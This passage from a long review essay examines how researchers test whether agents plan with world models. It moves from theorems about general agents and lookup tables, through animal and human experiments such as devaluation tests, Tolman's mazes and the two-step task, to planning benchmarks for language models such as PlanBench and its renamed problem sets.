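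| Steps of experience | Mean error at depth 10 | Mean error at depth 50 | Mean error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error at every depth. Deeper questions helped only up to a point, presumably because a question can't reveal knowledge the agent lacks. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption about δ. The method still worked, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

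But these agents were designed to plan. Each one built a world model from its experience and used it to calculate its actions. The experiment shows that the questions can recover a world model from an agent designed to have one. It didn't test an agent trained without one, which would have been more interesting.

### The world as its own best model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. As Richens and colleagues describe his position, all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that keep sensing and acting, without learning explicit representations of the world. A robot that needs to know whether a door is open can look at it. Chapman's block-stacking program worked in much the same way, since it kept checking the scene and never predicted the result of a move.

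Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Looking isn't enough for the goals in their proof, because the robot has to raise an arm before it has pressed the button at all, when none of the 25 results has happened yet. If it could first press the button a few hundred times and count the openings, it would need no prior knowledge. Brooks's approach works well for the rest of the task, because the robot only has to find its way back to the button and press it again.

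The theorem is a good argument against the view that a general agent can do without knowledge of its environment. It is a weaker argument against Brooks, who objected to explicit representations. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) points out that Brooks's argument leaves room for successful systems to rely on implicit models. The theorem requires only that the agent's policy contain the information in some form.

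### Passing the test from a table

A stored list of first moves is one such form. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 thresholds for each, the examiner has 50,000 questions, and a table can hold the best first move for each one. After that move, the agent only has to return to the right state and repeat an action, without counting how often the drawer has opened. Another 400 entries, one for each pair of current state and destination, store which action to take next.

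This table does as well on the examiner's questions as a perfect planner, and the examiner recovers the same probabilities from both. The table contains a world model in the theorem's sense, since its entries for the drawer encode the number 0.7 to within a few hundredths. Whoever filled it in had to know or learn that number. But when the agent raises its right arm, it is looking up an answer. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

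The maze agent with cached values had no world model. This is consistent with the theorem because that agent pursued only one goal. If it learned a separate value for each alternative in the drawer questions, those values would be the chances in the table above, and anyone could calculate 0.7 from them.

Goals drawn afresh from the whole class would defeat such a table, as fresh puzzles would, but they wouldn't rule out compact rules.

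*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the original goals need little foresight after the first move. They have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually press the button 25 times, and it is exactly as likely to succeed as an agent that walks straight to the button. A goal of depth 51 therefore requires knowledge for only one decision, and random movement is optimal for the rest.

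### When the agent sees only part of the state

Cifuentes uses this fact to extend the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. Even a blind agent can be optimal for these goals if its first moves are right, although it may achieve a goal without finding out that it has done so. The result requires goals defined by the true state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if speed counted.

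The same paper also covers agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because, on a two-way choice, an agent that tosses a coin for its first move always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its moves reveal nothing about what it knows.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) tests an agent's predictions by having it bet on whether a given series of actions will produce a given observation. A bet at even odds reveals only which outcome the agent thinks more likely, so an agent that puts the chance of rain at 60% bets the same way as one that puts it at 90%. Nayebi proves that even-odds bets can leave even a perfect agent's predictions undetermined. To measure them, a tester can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance until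 the agent switches. Ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning are enough to determine a perfect agent's prediction to within 0.05.

Success at such bets can also require memory. Suppose an agent sees someone put a key in a red box on one occasion and in a blue box on another, and each time it then faces the same two closed boxes. If it bets well both times, it must have kept some record of what it saw.

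### Uneven competence

Assuming a single failure rate for every goal is demanding, because real agents are good at some goals and very bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent cannot satisfy this assumption at unlimited depth if it bases each action only on its goal and the current state. Small shortfalls can compound across the parts of a goal, as mistakes do in Ord's model of long tasks. The original theorem still holds at any fixed depth, but its assumption is harder to meet at the depths where the recovered model would be most accurate.

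Nayebi responds by requiring a low failure rate only on average over the examiner's questions, which limits the model's average error. Lu and colleagues instead test the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For transitions that pass, they prove a bound that is much tighter than the original when δ is small and the goals are not very deep. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound allows an error of 0.043 at depth 51, compared with 0.105 under the original. The two are almost equal by depth 501.

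Their procedure requires the examiner to know the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether a transition passes, so it is useful for checking whether an agent knows something the examiner already knows. Lu and colleagues tried it in a maze with 625 cells, using agents that also planned their routes with a learned model. When the researchers put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agents reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agents often got stuck in loops.

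Lu and colleagues also show why an examiner has to check success in the real environment. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can invent a different environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. A model of the environment inferred from the behaviour alone might then describe the invented environment instead of the real one.

### When the examiner can't choose the goals

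All these tests need an agent that accepts any goal the examiner sets. A chess program pursues a single goal, and an examiner can't instruct a rat to make a drawer open at most 12 times out of 25. Harwood and colleagues consider the goals in the original proof unnatural for a related reason, and ask what an examiner can learn from an agent that is optimal for just one reward function.

If every possible environment is equally likely at the start, learning which policy is best provides exactly s × log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where s is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so most of its details remain unknown.

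Writing the policy down as a table, with one of five actions for each of 20 states, also takes about 46 bits. The table therefore holds all the information this measure counts, and an agent that only looks up its moves scores as high as one that plans them.

### From having a model to planning with it

Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the same knowledge of the world can support decision-time planning, background planning or a learned policy that acts directly. An agent that uses any of the three could pass the tests in this section if it had learned enough.

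Having a model doesn't guarantee good planning either. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that agents able to carry out a certain range of instructions must have partial world models, which predict the results of some actions in some situations. They treat searching with a model as a separate problem. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to stack three blocks, and its planner used the simulator as a perfect model. A second component chose which actions the planner considered. When that component made mistakes and the planner had limited time to search, the robot failed badly even though every prediction was correct.

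Richens and colleagues note that an agent with an accurate model may still fail at many goals because it plans badly, in which case their method might not recover what the agent knows.

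## Tests of planning in animals and people

Psychologists cannot give a rat goals in words. To find out what an animal knows and how it uses that knowledge, they usually let it learn a task, change one thing about the task, and watch what the animal does first. They may change the goal, for example by moving the food or making the animal dislike it, or the map, meaning which places or actions lead where. The first choice is the most informative because the animal can base later choices on the result of the first.

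Suppose an experimenter trains two agents, one with cached values and one with a map, in the maze with two rewards until both always turn right. She then moves the reward of 10 from the end of the corridor to the left, where it replaces the reward of 1, and leaves the end of the corridor empty. She places each agent directly at both locations in turn, so that it learns what is there without walking from the start, and then returns it to the start.

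The agent with the map changes two rewards on it, simulates both routes and turns left. The other agent's stored numbers at the start are still 10 for right and 1 for left, so it turns right. The new 0 takes three runs to spread back to the start, as the 10 did, so this agent first turns left on its fourth run. Over 100 runs, the planner collects 1,000 and the other agent collects 970. The first choice therefore distinguishes the agents more clearly than the success score, which differs by only 3%.

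Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) stress in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that this difference doesn't depend on learning speed, so a faster learner with cached values would still get the first choice wrong.

### Learning a maze without food

The American psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn more than responses. In 1930, he and Charles Honzik let some rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end, then put food there on the eleventh day. By the next day, these rats were making about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the beginning, which had needed many days to get that far. The unrewarded rats had evidently learned something about the maze as they wandered. Psychologists call this latent learning.

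The comparison with the rewarded rats shows that one rewarded run was not enough by itself to produce the improvement. It doesn't show what the other rats had stored during the first ten days, or whether they compared routes when they used it. They had also walked all the way to the food before they improved. Russek and colleagues gave their simulated agents a stricter test, closer to the maze example. An agent explores, is then placed repeatedly at the reward, and has to find the shortest route from the start on its first attempt.

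### Making the reward worse

Experimenters can also leave the food where it is and change how much the animal wants it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then made one group averse to the lever food by making the rats ill after they ate it, and made a control group averse to the free food in the same way. Finally, they let both groups press the lever, which no longer delivered food.

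The rats that had become averse to the lever's food pressed less. Both groups had learned to press and both had been ill, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box can't explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson also checked that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. The lever gave no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant.

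A cached value for pressing cannot explain this result on its own, since nothing had happened after a press to lower that value. The rats must have stored some link between the lever and the particular food. But that link covers only one step, so a rat can pass the test without comparing sequences of actions or looking further ahead than the next meal.

Rats don't always pass devaluation tests. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that after long training, under suitable conditions, animals keep working for a food they no longer want. Animals with less training do adjust, so the well-trained ones may still know what the lever produces but not use that knowledge. Failing the test is therefore evidence of habit, but poor evidence that the animal has no world model.

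### Blocked routes and shortcuts

Tolman and Honzik also tested what rats do when a familiar route is blocked. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* describes their maze, in which three alleys of different lengths led from the start to the food. The two shorter alleys shared a final stretch, so a barrier there closed both. After meeting the barrier, a rat that had only learned to rank the alleys would try the second-shortest, while one that worked out that both were closed would go straight to the longest. Russek and colleagues say there is at least some early evidence that animals can adapt correctly to such detours.

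Tolman's best-known test of this kind required rats to choose a route they had never taken. In 1946, he and two colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a winding path. They then blocked the path and offered 18 new ones, spread out like the rays of the sun. One led almost directly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took that one, compared with about 8% expected from an even choice among the 12 paths included in the comparison.

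*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews this experiment and its replications. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of 47 experiments from 13 published studies. They favoured paths next to the one they had learned in 32% of the experiments and had no preference in 26%.

The original also had weaknesses as a test of planning. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room, so a rat could have taken the "shortcut" by heading for the lamp. Tolman's team also didn't record a real first choice, because they counted a path only when a rat ran to the end of it. Every rat first circled the central table and tried at least two paths, and the average rat took three and a half minutes.

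Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze on its own is a poor demonstration of map-based navigation. Failing it also proves little about an animal's ability to plan, because the animal might compare familiar routes very well and still be unable to work out where an unfamiliar path leads.

### Storing where actions lead

Changing the goal and changing the map look like two versions of one test, but an agent can pass the first and fail the second. Russek and colleagues show this with the *successor representation*, an idea that Peter Dayan introduced. For each place, the agent stores how many times it expects to visit every other place from there on, with later visits counting for less. It stores the reward in each place separately. The value of a place s is then

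V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′, R(s′) is the reward there, and the sum runs over all places.

In the maze, if we ignore the discount for later visits, an agent of this kind expects to visit three places once each if it turns right and one place if it turns left. When the reward of 10 moves to the left, the agent updates the rewards for two places, multiplies each place's reward by its expected visits, and adds the results for each turn. Turning right is now worth 0 and turning left is worth 10, so it goes left on its first attempt, as the planner does. But it looked up where each turn leads and worked out only how good that would be.

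The experimenter could instead leave the rewards unchanged and build a wall just before the end of the corridor. She places the agent with stored expectations next to the wall, where it learns that it can no longer reach the reward of 10. Back at the start, it still turns right and walks into the dead end, because its expectations for the start still include a visit to the 10. The agent with a map simulates the walk down the corridor, finds the wall in the way and turns left for the reward of 1.

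The agent's stored expectations of future visits also depend on its habits. If it has always walked away from one corner, it expects no visits there, and a large new reward in that corner adds nothing to the value it assigns to the start. Russek and colleagues designed a third test to expose this weakness, in which a larger reward appears away from the agent's usual path. They ran several kinds of agent through grid mazes and examined the first choice after each change.

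| Simulated agent | New reward in a known place | Blocked route | Larger reward off the usual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values with one step of lookahead | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stored successor representation | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation recalculated from a world model and old habits | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Successor representation updated by replaying experience | Passes | Passes | Passes |
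| Cached values updated by replaying experience | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Full planning with a world model | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agents that replay experience are background planners because they do so between choices. In the third test, the replay agent with a successor representation replayed 10,000 remembered steps after it found the new reward, so when it returned to the start, it only had to look up its updated values. If an agent had time to update its values after a change, a correct first choice therefore doesn't show that it planned at the moment of choosing.

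Timing could help separate these agents. Without enough replay, the agent with cached values fails all three tests and the one with a successor representation fails the last two. Russek and colleagues suggest limiting replay by shortening the rest period or filling it with a distracting task. Hurrying the subject's choice should instead impair the performance of an agent that searches when it chooses.

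Experimenters have run similar tests on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes one in which participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, and say which sequence's first stimulus they prefer. Either swap reverses the right answer, but without further experience of the whole sequence, a successor representation can adjust to swapped rewards and not to swapped stimuli.

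*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* summarises earlier work in which people had difficulty when the links between states or the best policy changed. This fits a successor representation, although the difficulty may also arise because people find a changed link harder to learn or remember than a changed reward. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) write in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that much behavioural and neural evidence points to such a representation in people and animals, but that how they acquire it is unknown.

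### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives one informative observation per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that changes the goal's value slightly on every trial, so each person provides about 200 such observations.

On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow screen 30% of the time. For B, the percentages are reversed. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These four chances drift slowly throughout the experiment, but the 70% and 30% never change.

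Trials with the rare transition help distinguish planning from repeating rewarded choices. Suppose someone values both screens at 0.5, chooses A, reaches yellow through the rare transition and wins there. If she moves her estimate for yellow halfway towards the result, it rises to 0.75. A planner who knows the transitions works out that A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. She switches to B, because B usually leads to yellow. Someone who repeats rewarded choices raises the value of A and stays with it.

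| Last trial | Repeating rewarded choices | Planning with the transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Stay | Stay |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, win | Stay | Switch |
| Rare screen, no win | Switch | Stay |

These are tendencies, so the analysis looks at how often people repeat their first choice after each kind of trial. Daw and colleagues tested 17 people and found a mixture of the two strategies. Wins made people more likely to repeat a choice overall, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare. When they fitted a model that blends the two strategies, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

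The result rules out the simplest habit, in which a win strengthens whatever choice came before it. A successor representation could still explain it, because the transitions stay fixed and only the rewards change. Planning can also be mistaken for habit. Akam and colleagues mention a proposal that people who seem to repeat rewarded choices are really planning over ready-made sequences of actions.

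### Habits that look like planning

In the two-step task, too, only the pattern of choices distinguishes planning from habit, because both strategies can succeed equally often. Akam and colleagues simulated both, each with the settings that maximized its reward. The habitual strategy won on 55.8% of trials and the planning strategy on 55.7%. Random choices win on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning brought no advantage in this task.

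People may cooperate with a task like this if someone explains it to them, but animals tend to give up on a difficult strategy that earns no more reward than an easy one. Akam and colleagues therefore examined a simplified task in which planning earns more. The usual transition happens 80% of the time, and each screen has only one option. One screen gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates switch every 50 trials. The planner is now rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the simple habit on 59.4%. But in this version, other strategies can produce a pattern like the planner's.

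Even the simple habit looks like planning under the standard analysis, although it ignores the transitions. Suppose green is currently the better screen, so A is the correct choice. A correct choice leads to a rare transition and a win on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of trials, while a wrong choice does so on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. A win after a rare transition therefore suggests that the agent chose wrongly. Agents mostly choose wrongly when their two stored values are close, and an agent with close values is more likely to switch next time. So the habit tends to switch more after these wins than after wins that follow a common transition, as a planner would. Akam and colleagues confirmed that the analysis can remove this effect by including whether the last choice was correct.

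That correction doesn't work against an agent with a richer description of its situation. The *reward-as-cue* agent remembers where it was on the last trial and whether it won. It learns by trial and error to follow four rules:

- After a win on green, choose A.
- After a win on yellow, choose B.
- After no win on green, choose B.
- After no win on yellow, choose A.

These rules match the planner's column in the table exactly. Given the probabilities, an agent following them wins about 60% of trials, slightly more than with the simple habit. It doesn't need to know that A usually leads to green, and it has nothing to relearn when the screens trade places, because the same rules remain correct.

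An examiner can still tell this agent from a planner by checking how earlier trials affect its choices. The agent's choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's choices also reflect wins from several trials earlier, with older wins having gradually less influence.

The *latent-state* agent also passes that check. It treats either green or yellow as the good screen at any time and estimates the probability of each. If the estimate starts at even odds, a win on green raises the probability that green is good to 80%, and a second win raises it to about 94% if the screens haven't traded places. The agent then follows a fixed rule, usually choosing A if green is probably good and B if yellow is. It wins about as often as the planner and its choices look very similar, but it never predicts what A or B will lead to.

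*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from the task for this reason. The paper assesses Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It says that an agent needs, among other things, an internal representation of the transitions to do the two-step task, but neither of these two habit-like agents has one.

With enough data, Akam and colleagues could tell the latent-state agent from the planner by checking which model made the choices more probable. But their data came from simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, with agents that followed the models exactly. Real subjects make far fewer choices, probably mix strategies, and won't follow any model as closely.

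Akam and colleagues don't think these habits explain most of the results in people, because participants usually complete only about 200 trials and the experimenters explain the transitions beforehand. The worry is greater for animals that practise for months. It also applies to people with a lot of practice, who keep showing the planning pattern even while doing a demanding second task. Akam and colleagues suggest that these people may have replaced planning with something like the latent-state habit.

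One remedy, used in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, is to have A and B occasionally swap their usual screens, in addition to changing the rewards. A win on green then no longer means that A is the better choice, so the four rules stop working. An agent could still use a slightly larger table, with one entry for each combination of which screen is good and which option leads to it. But to use that table it has to keep track of where the options lead, so it would have a small world model even if it only looked up its choices.

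### Ravens, stones and bottle caps

Studies of planning in natural behavior, such as birds hiding food for later, have a different problem, because evolution may have given the animals a special ability for that one task. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, chose tasks that ravens don't perform in nature. The birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus to get food, and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. They then had to choose between the useful object and several useless ones well before they could use it. They usually chose correctly, with delays of up to 17 hours, and passed up a smaller treat to do so. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan flexibly for the future.

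Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated this experiment and an earlier one with bonobos and orangutans, using an agent that can't imagine the future at all. The agent stores a value v for each action in each situation and a value w for each situation or object. After an action leads to something new, it updates both:

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v) and Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w),

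where u′ is the inborn value of the new thing, w′ is its learned value and α is the learning rate.

In training, using the stone at the apparatus leads to food, so the apparatus gains value. Taking the stone leads to the apparatus, so the stone gains value too. These values work like the cached values in the maze. By the time of the test, the bird already prefers the stone. The length of the delay hardly matters, because the values are stored in long-term memory.

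The same values also account for self-control, which here means passing up a small treat to take the stone. Lind set the value of the good food at 6, that of the small treat at 2, and α at 0.2. If we ignore the small penalty for acting, taking the stone becomes worth more than the treat after about six rewarded trials. The ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap, and they kept earning food for correct choices during the test.

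The simulations reproduced the main patterns, including the higher scores of the ravens, which had more training than the apes. They underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone. They were also a poor match for one experiment in which two new apes brought back the right tool only 2 times in 16. A version of the agent without the w values failed and learned to take the small treat.

Lind had to guess the animals' starting preferences and how much they valued each food, so the good fit is limited evidence that ravens work this way. But he claims only that nobody can rule out associative learning, and the simulation is enough to support that claim. He is less convincing when he cites programs that beat people at Go and chess as examples of associative learning, because the best-known of those programs also search ahead during play.

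Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. In a reply to critics, Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently sense, in an area where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind's agent meets that definition, but it doesn't plan in the narrower sense because it doesn't work out consequences when it chooses.

Lind advises experimenters to hold tests without rewards, as Adams and Dickinson did, so that animals can't learn during the test. Experimenters could also change what an action leads to before the test. For example, ravens could see that the apparatus no longer gives food, then be offered a choice between the stone and a treat somewhere else. A bird relying on the stone's stored value would still take the stone, while a bird that worked out what it could do with the stone should take the treat.

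### Estimating how far ahead people look

The experiments so far test whether a subject looks ahead at all. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how far people look ahead, using a version of noughts and crosses in which players need four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Their model of a player scores a position by its visible features, explores the most promising continuations and stops after a while. They chose the settings that made people's moves most probable, then measured how deeply the model searched with those settings. They found that more expert players searched more deeply.

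*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reuses this model to represent people with hours of practice. With the average setting from the earlier data, the model explores 636 times before a move, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. For people who are new to a game, the paper proposes a model that judges positions more simply and searches less deeply.

This method can rule out a particular short-sighted player if that player would rarely make the moves that people make. But the estimated depth depends on how the model scores positions. A player who recognises a winning pattern may make the same move as one who searches five moves ahead. If the model's scoring leaves out that pattern, the estimated depth will be high for both players.

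*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* addresses this weakness by training networks on a very large number of human moves. The networks are used to estimate how well any model could predict those moves, and therefore how much the planning model is missing. They can help improve the planning model's scoring, but they can't show whether people search, because a network may predict a planner's moves without searching itself.

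Another approach is to control the planning depth that a puzzle requires. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people trace a path on their phones through a grid of points to collect a set of gems, without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem works in some puzzles, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to consider up to eight gems at once. Success on the harder puzzles rules out the nearest-gem rule, the short-sighted strategy the designers had in mind, but a player might still succeed with a better rule, such as first collecting any gem that would be hard to reach later.

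## Planning tests for language-model agents

Language models can read instructions, so an examiner can give one the complete rules of a small world and ask for a plan, which isn't possible with a rat. The model doesn't have to discover what its actions do, and missing information can't explain a failure.

Most of these tests take their problems from automated planning, the branch of AI that builds planning programs. Each problem lists the possible actions, what must be true before the agent can take them, and what they change. In Blocksworld, for example, an agent can pick up a block only if its hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A program called a validator runs a proposed plan one action at a time and checks whether every action is allowed and the final state meets the goal.

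### PlanBench and its disguised problems

Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on such problems in 2023 with a benchmark called PlanBench. Its Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, according to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the structure of the problems but changes the names. "Deceptive" variants use ordinary words with the wrong meaning, so "unstack" might become "feast", and others use random strings. The names don't affect a planning program, but a model that reproduces solutions it has seen for blocks should fail.

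Early models often produced plans that looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the terms in a problem were renamed, according to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026). Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised only 27% of the Blocksworld problems that had no solution.

A language model may do worse on a renamed planning problem because it was matching familiar wording instead of planning, or because the new names make the problem harder to read. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separated these explanations by renaming a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The possible states and shortest plans stayed the same, so the amount of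 search required can't explain the drop. The model never refused to answer, but more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules. A low score on Mystery Blocksworld may therefore mean that a model loses track of unfamiliar words, whether or not it can look ahead.

Debnath and colleagues also found that a decades-old formula could estimate the length of the shortest plan without finding the plan. The formula treats every action as if it undid nothing, so a block still counts as being on the table after the agent picks it up. In three types of problem, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true lengths. The comparison included only fairly easy problems, which a simple search program could solve within a small budget. An agent with estimates this good may need very little search to solve these problems.

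### What near-perfect scores show

Some recent models score close to the maximum on PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models both alone and in a system where the model translates the problem into PDDL and a separate planning program searches for a plan. The table gives success rates in percent.

| PlanBench task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
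|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics with deceptive names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

GPT-5.4 combined with a planner certainly plans, though the planner does all the searching. Gemini 3 Flash performs about as well without a planner, but its score doesn't show whether it also searched.

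GPT-5.4's low scores are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6% on the same four tasks, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%. It seems unlikely that the newer model is so much worse at planning, so the difference may come from settings such as how much each model reasoned before it answered.

La Malfa and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer matched a reference plan. When they repeated the judging on GPT-5.4's answers, its PlanBench scores varied by 6 to 10 points, far less than the gap between the models. They also found more systematic errors in another benchmark's trip-planning task. The reference answers count a travel day as time spent in both cities, and some GPT models lost marks because they counted it only for the departure city.

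AIMS's *PlanBench*, an online collection of results from 42 test subjects, still lists the benchmark as unsaturated, but Gemini 3 Flash has little room left to improve. Such scores refute the claim that language models can't solve these problems, but they are weak evidence of planning because the problems are so small. Five labelled blocks can form only 501 arrangements of stacks. A table with a next action for every pair of current and goal arrangements would need about 250,000 entries, which would fit easily on a phone. A model doesn't even need the table if it can apply a good general rule for stacking blocks.

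Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new and much larger problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three leading planning programs solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and the older GPT-4.1 from 20 to none.

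Gemini's written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight renamed domains, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. It solved seven fewer problems in each group of four when the domains were renamed, so its success doesn't seem to depend on recognising a familiar puzzle.

The agent could not have stored an answer for each problem, because the problems were new and there are too many possible arrangements. It could still have followed a compact rule. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This takes at most four actions per block, or 1,908 for 477 blocks, and the agent never has to compare two possible futures. Chapman's Blockhead program succeeded in a similar way.

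The language models did particularly well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, one of these domains, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45 problems, while the best planning program solved 38. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, Gemini solved 15 problems, fewer than any of the three planning programs. But Gemini beat all three in Floortile, where a robot can also trap itself behind tiles it has painted, so the models don't always do badly when mistakes are permanent.

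The test accepts any valid plan, however long. If it required the shortest plan, putting everything on the table would usually fail. Corrêa and colleagues did not test this harder task, and they report that planning programs still have a decisive advantage on it.

### Committing to a plan or acting step by step

An agent that must submit a whole plan before acting can't observe the result of one action before choosing the next. Its tenth action must be allowed in the state that the first nine will produce, but the agent has to choose that action without seeing the state. It must either predict that state or follow a routine in which the rules always allow each step after the previous ones.

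Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared this kind of test with one in which the agent acts step by step. They wrote 50 tasks in plain English, ten of them impossible, and kept a hidden PDDL version of each for checking. In one condition, the model read the task and returned a complete plan or declared that there was none. In the other, it used tools to inspect and change the current state, and any action that broke the rules ended the run.

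All four models did worse acting step by step than writing whole plans. GPT-4o had the best result with both methods, at 77.5% of the solvable tasks with whole plans and 40% step by step. Acting step by step should never be a disadvantage in this set-up, because an agent can read the whole task with four calls, write a complete plan, carry it out and submit the result. For a plan of ten actions that takes 15 calls, and the limit is 30. The lower scores must therefore come from how the agents chose to act.

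The study's other measures help to locate that fault.

- **Executability** is the share of runs that never break a rule. With whole plans, 89% of the failures on solvable tasks contained an action that the rules didn't allow. Very few plans were legal but ended in the wrong place. Such a model has mostly lost track of the state, which is a different weakness from ignoring later consequences.
- **Relative plan length** is the length of the shortest plan divided by the length of the agent's plan. Among successful whole plans, 83% were as short as possible and the average ratio was 0.95. The models were therefore not wandering until they hit the goal. They could still have used routines, because some long tasks have a shortest solution that repeats one simple pattern.
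- **Inspection** is how often the agent checks the state between one action and the next. It did so before only 7.3% of its actions. An agent with good predictions wouldn't need to look, but about two thirds of the step-by-step runs on solvable tasks ended with an illegal action. The agents neither predicted the state reliably nor reacted to the actual one.
- **Recognition of impossible tasks** was rare, at 32 of 360 attempts. Only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks ended with a false claim that no plan existed.

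Impossible tasks help distinguish planning from reactive solving because an agent that only chooses a sensible-looking next action will nearly always find one. To recognize that a task is impossible, an agent has to rule out every route or find a reason none can work. But sometimes that reason is easy to find. More than half of the correct answers in the whole-plan condition came from one task, in which a robot could never pick up a ball because neither of its grippers was free.

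The study also tested Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes several continuations of a plan, scores them and develops the best ones. This has the form of a search, but it used about 22 times as much text as a direct answer, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.5% to 42.5%. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 40 solvable tasks. Still, a search needs accurate predictions and scores, and here both came from a model that repeatedly failed to track the state.

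Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose to test older models that had not been trained in long reasoning, so their percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. The measures would work just as well on newer models.

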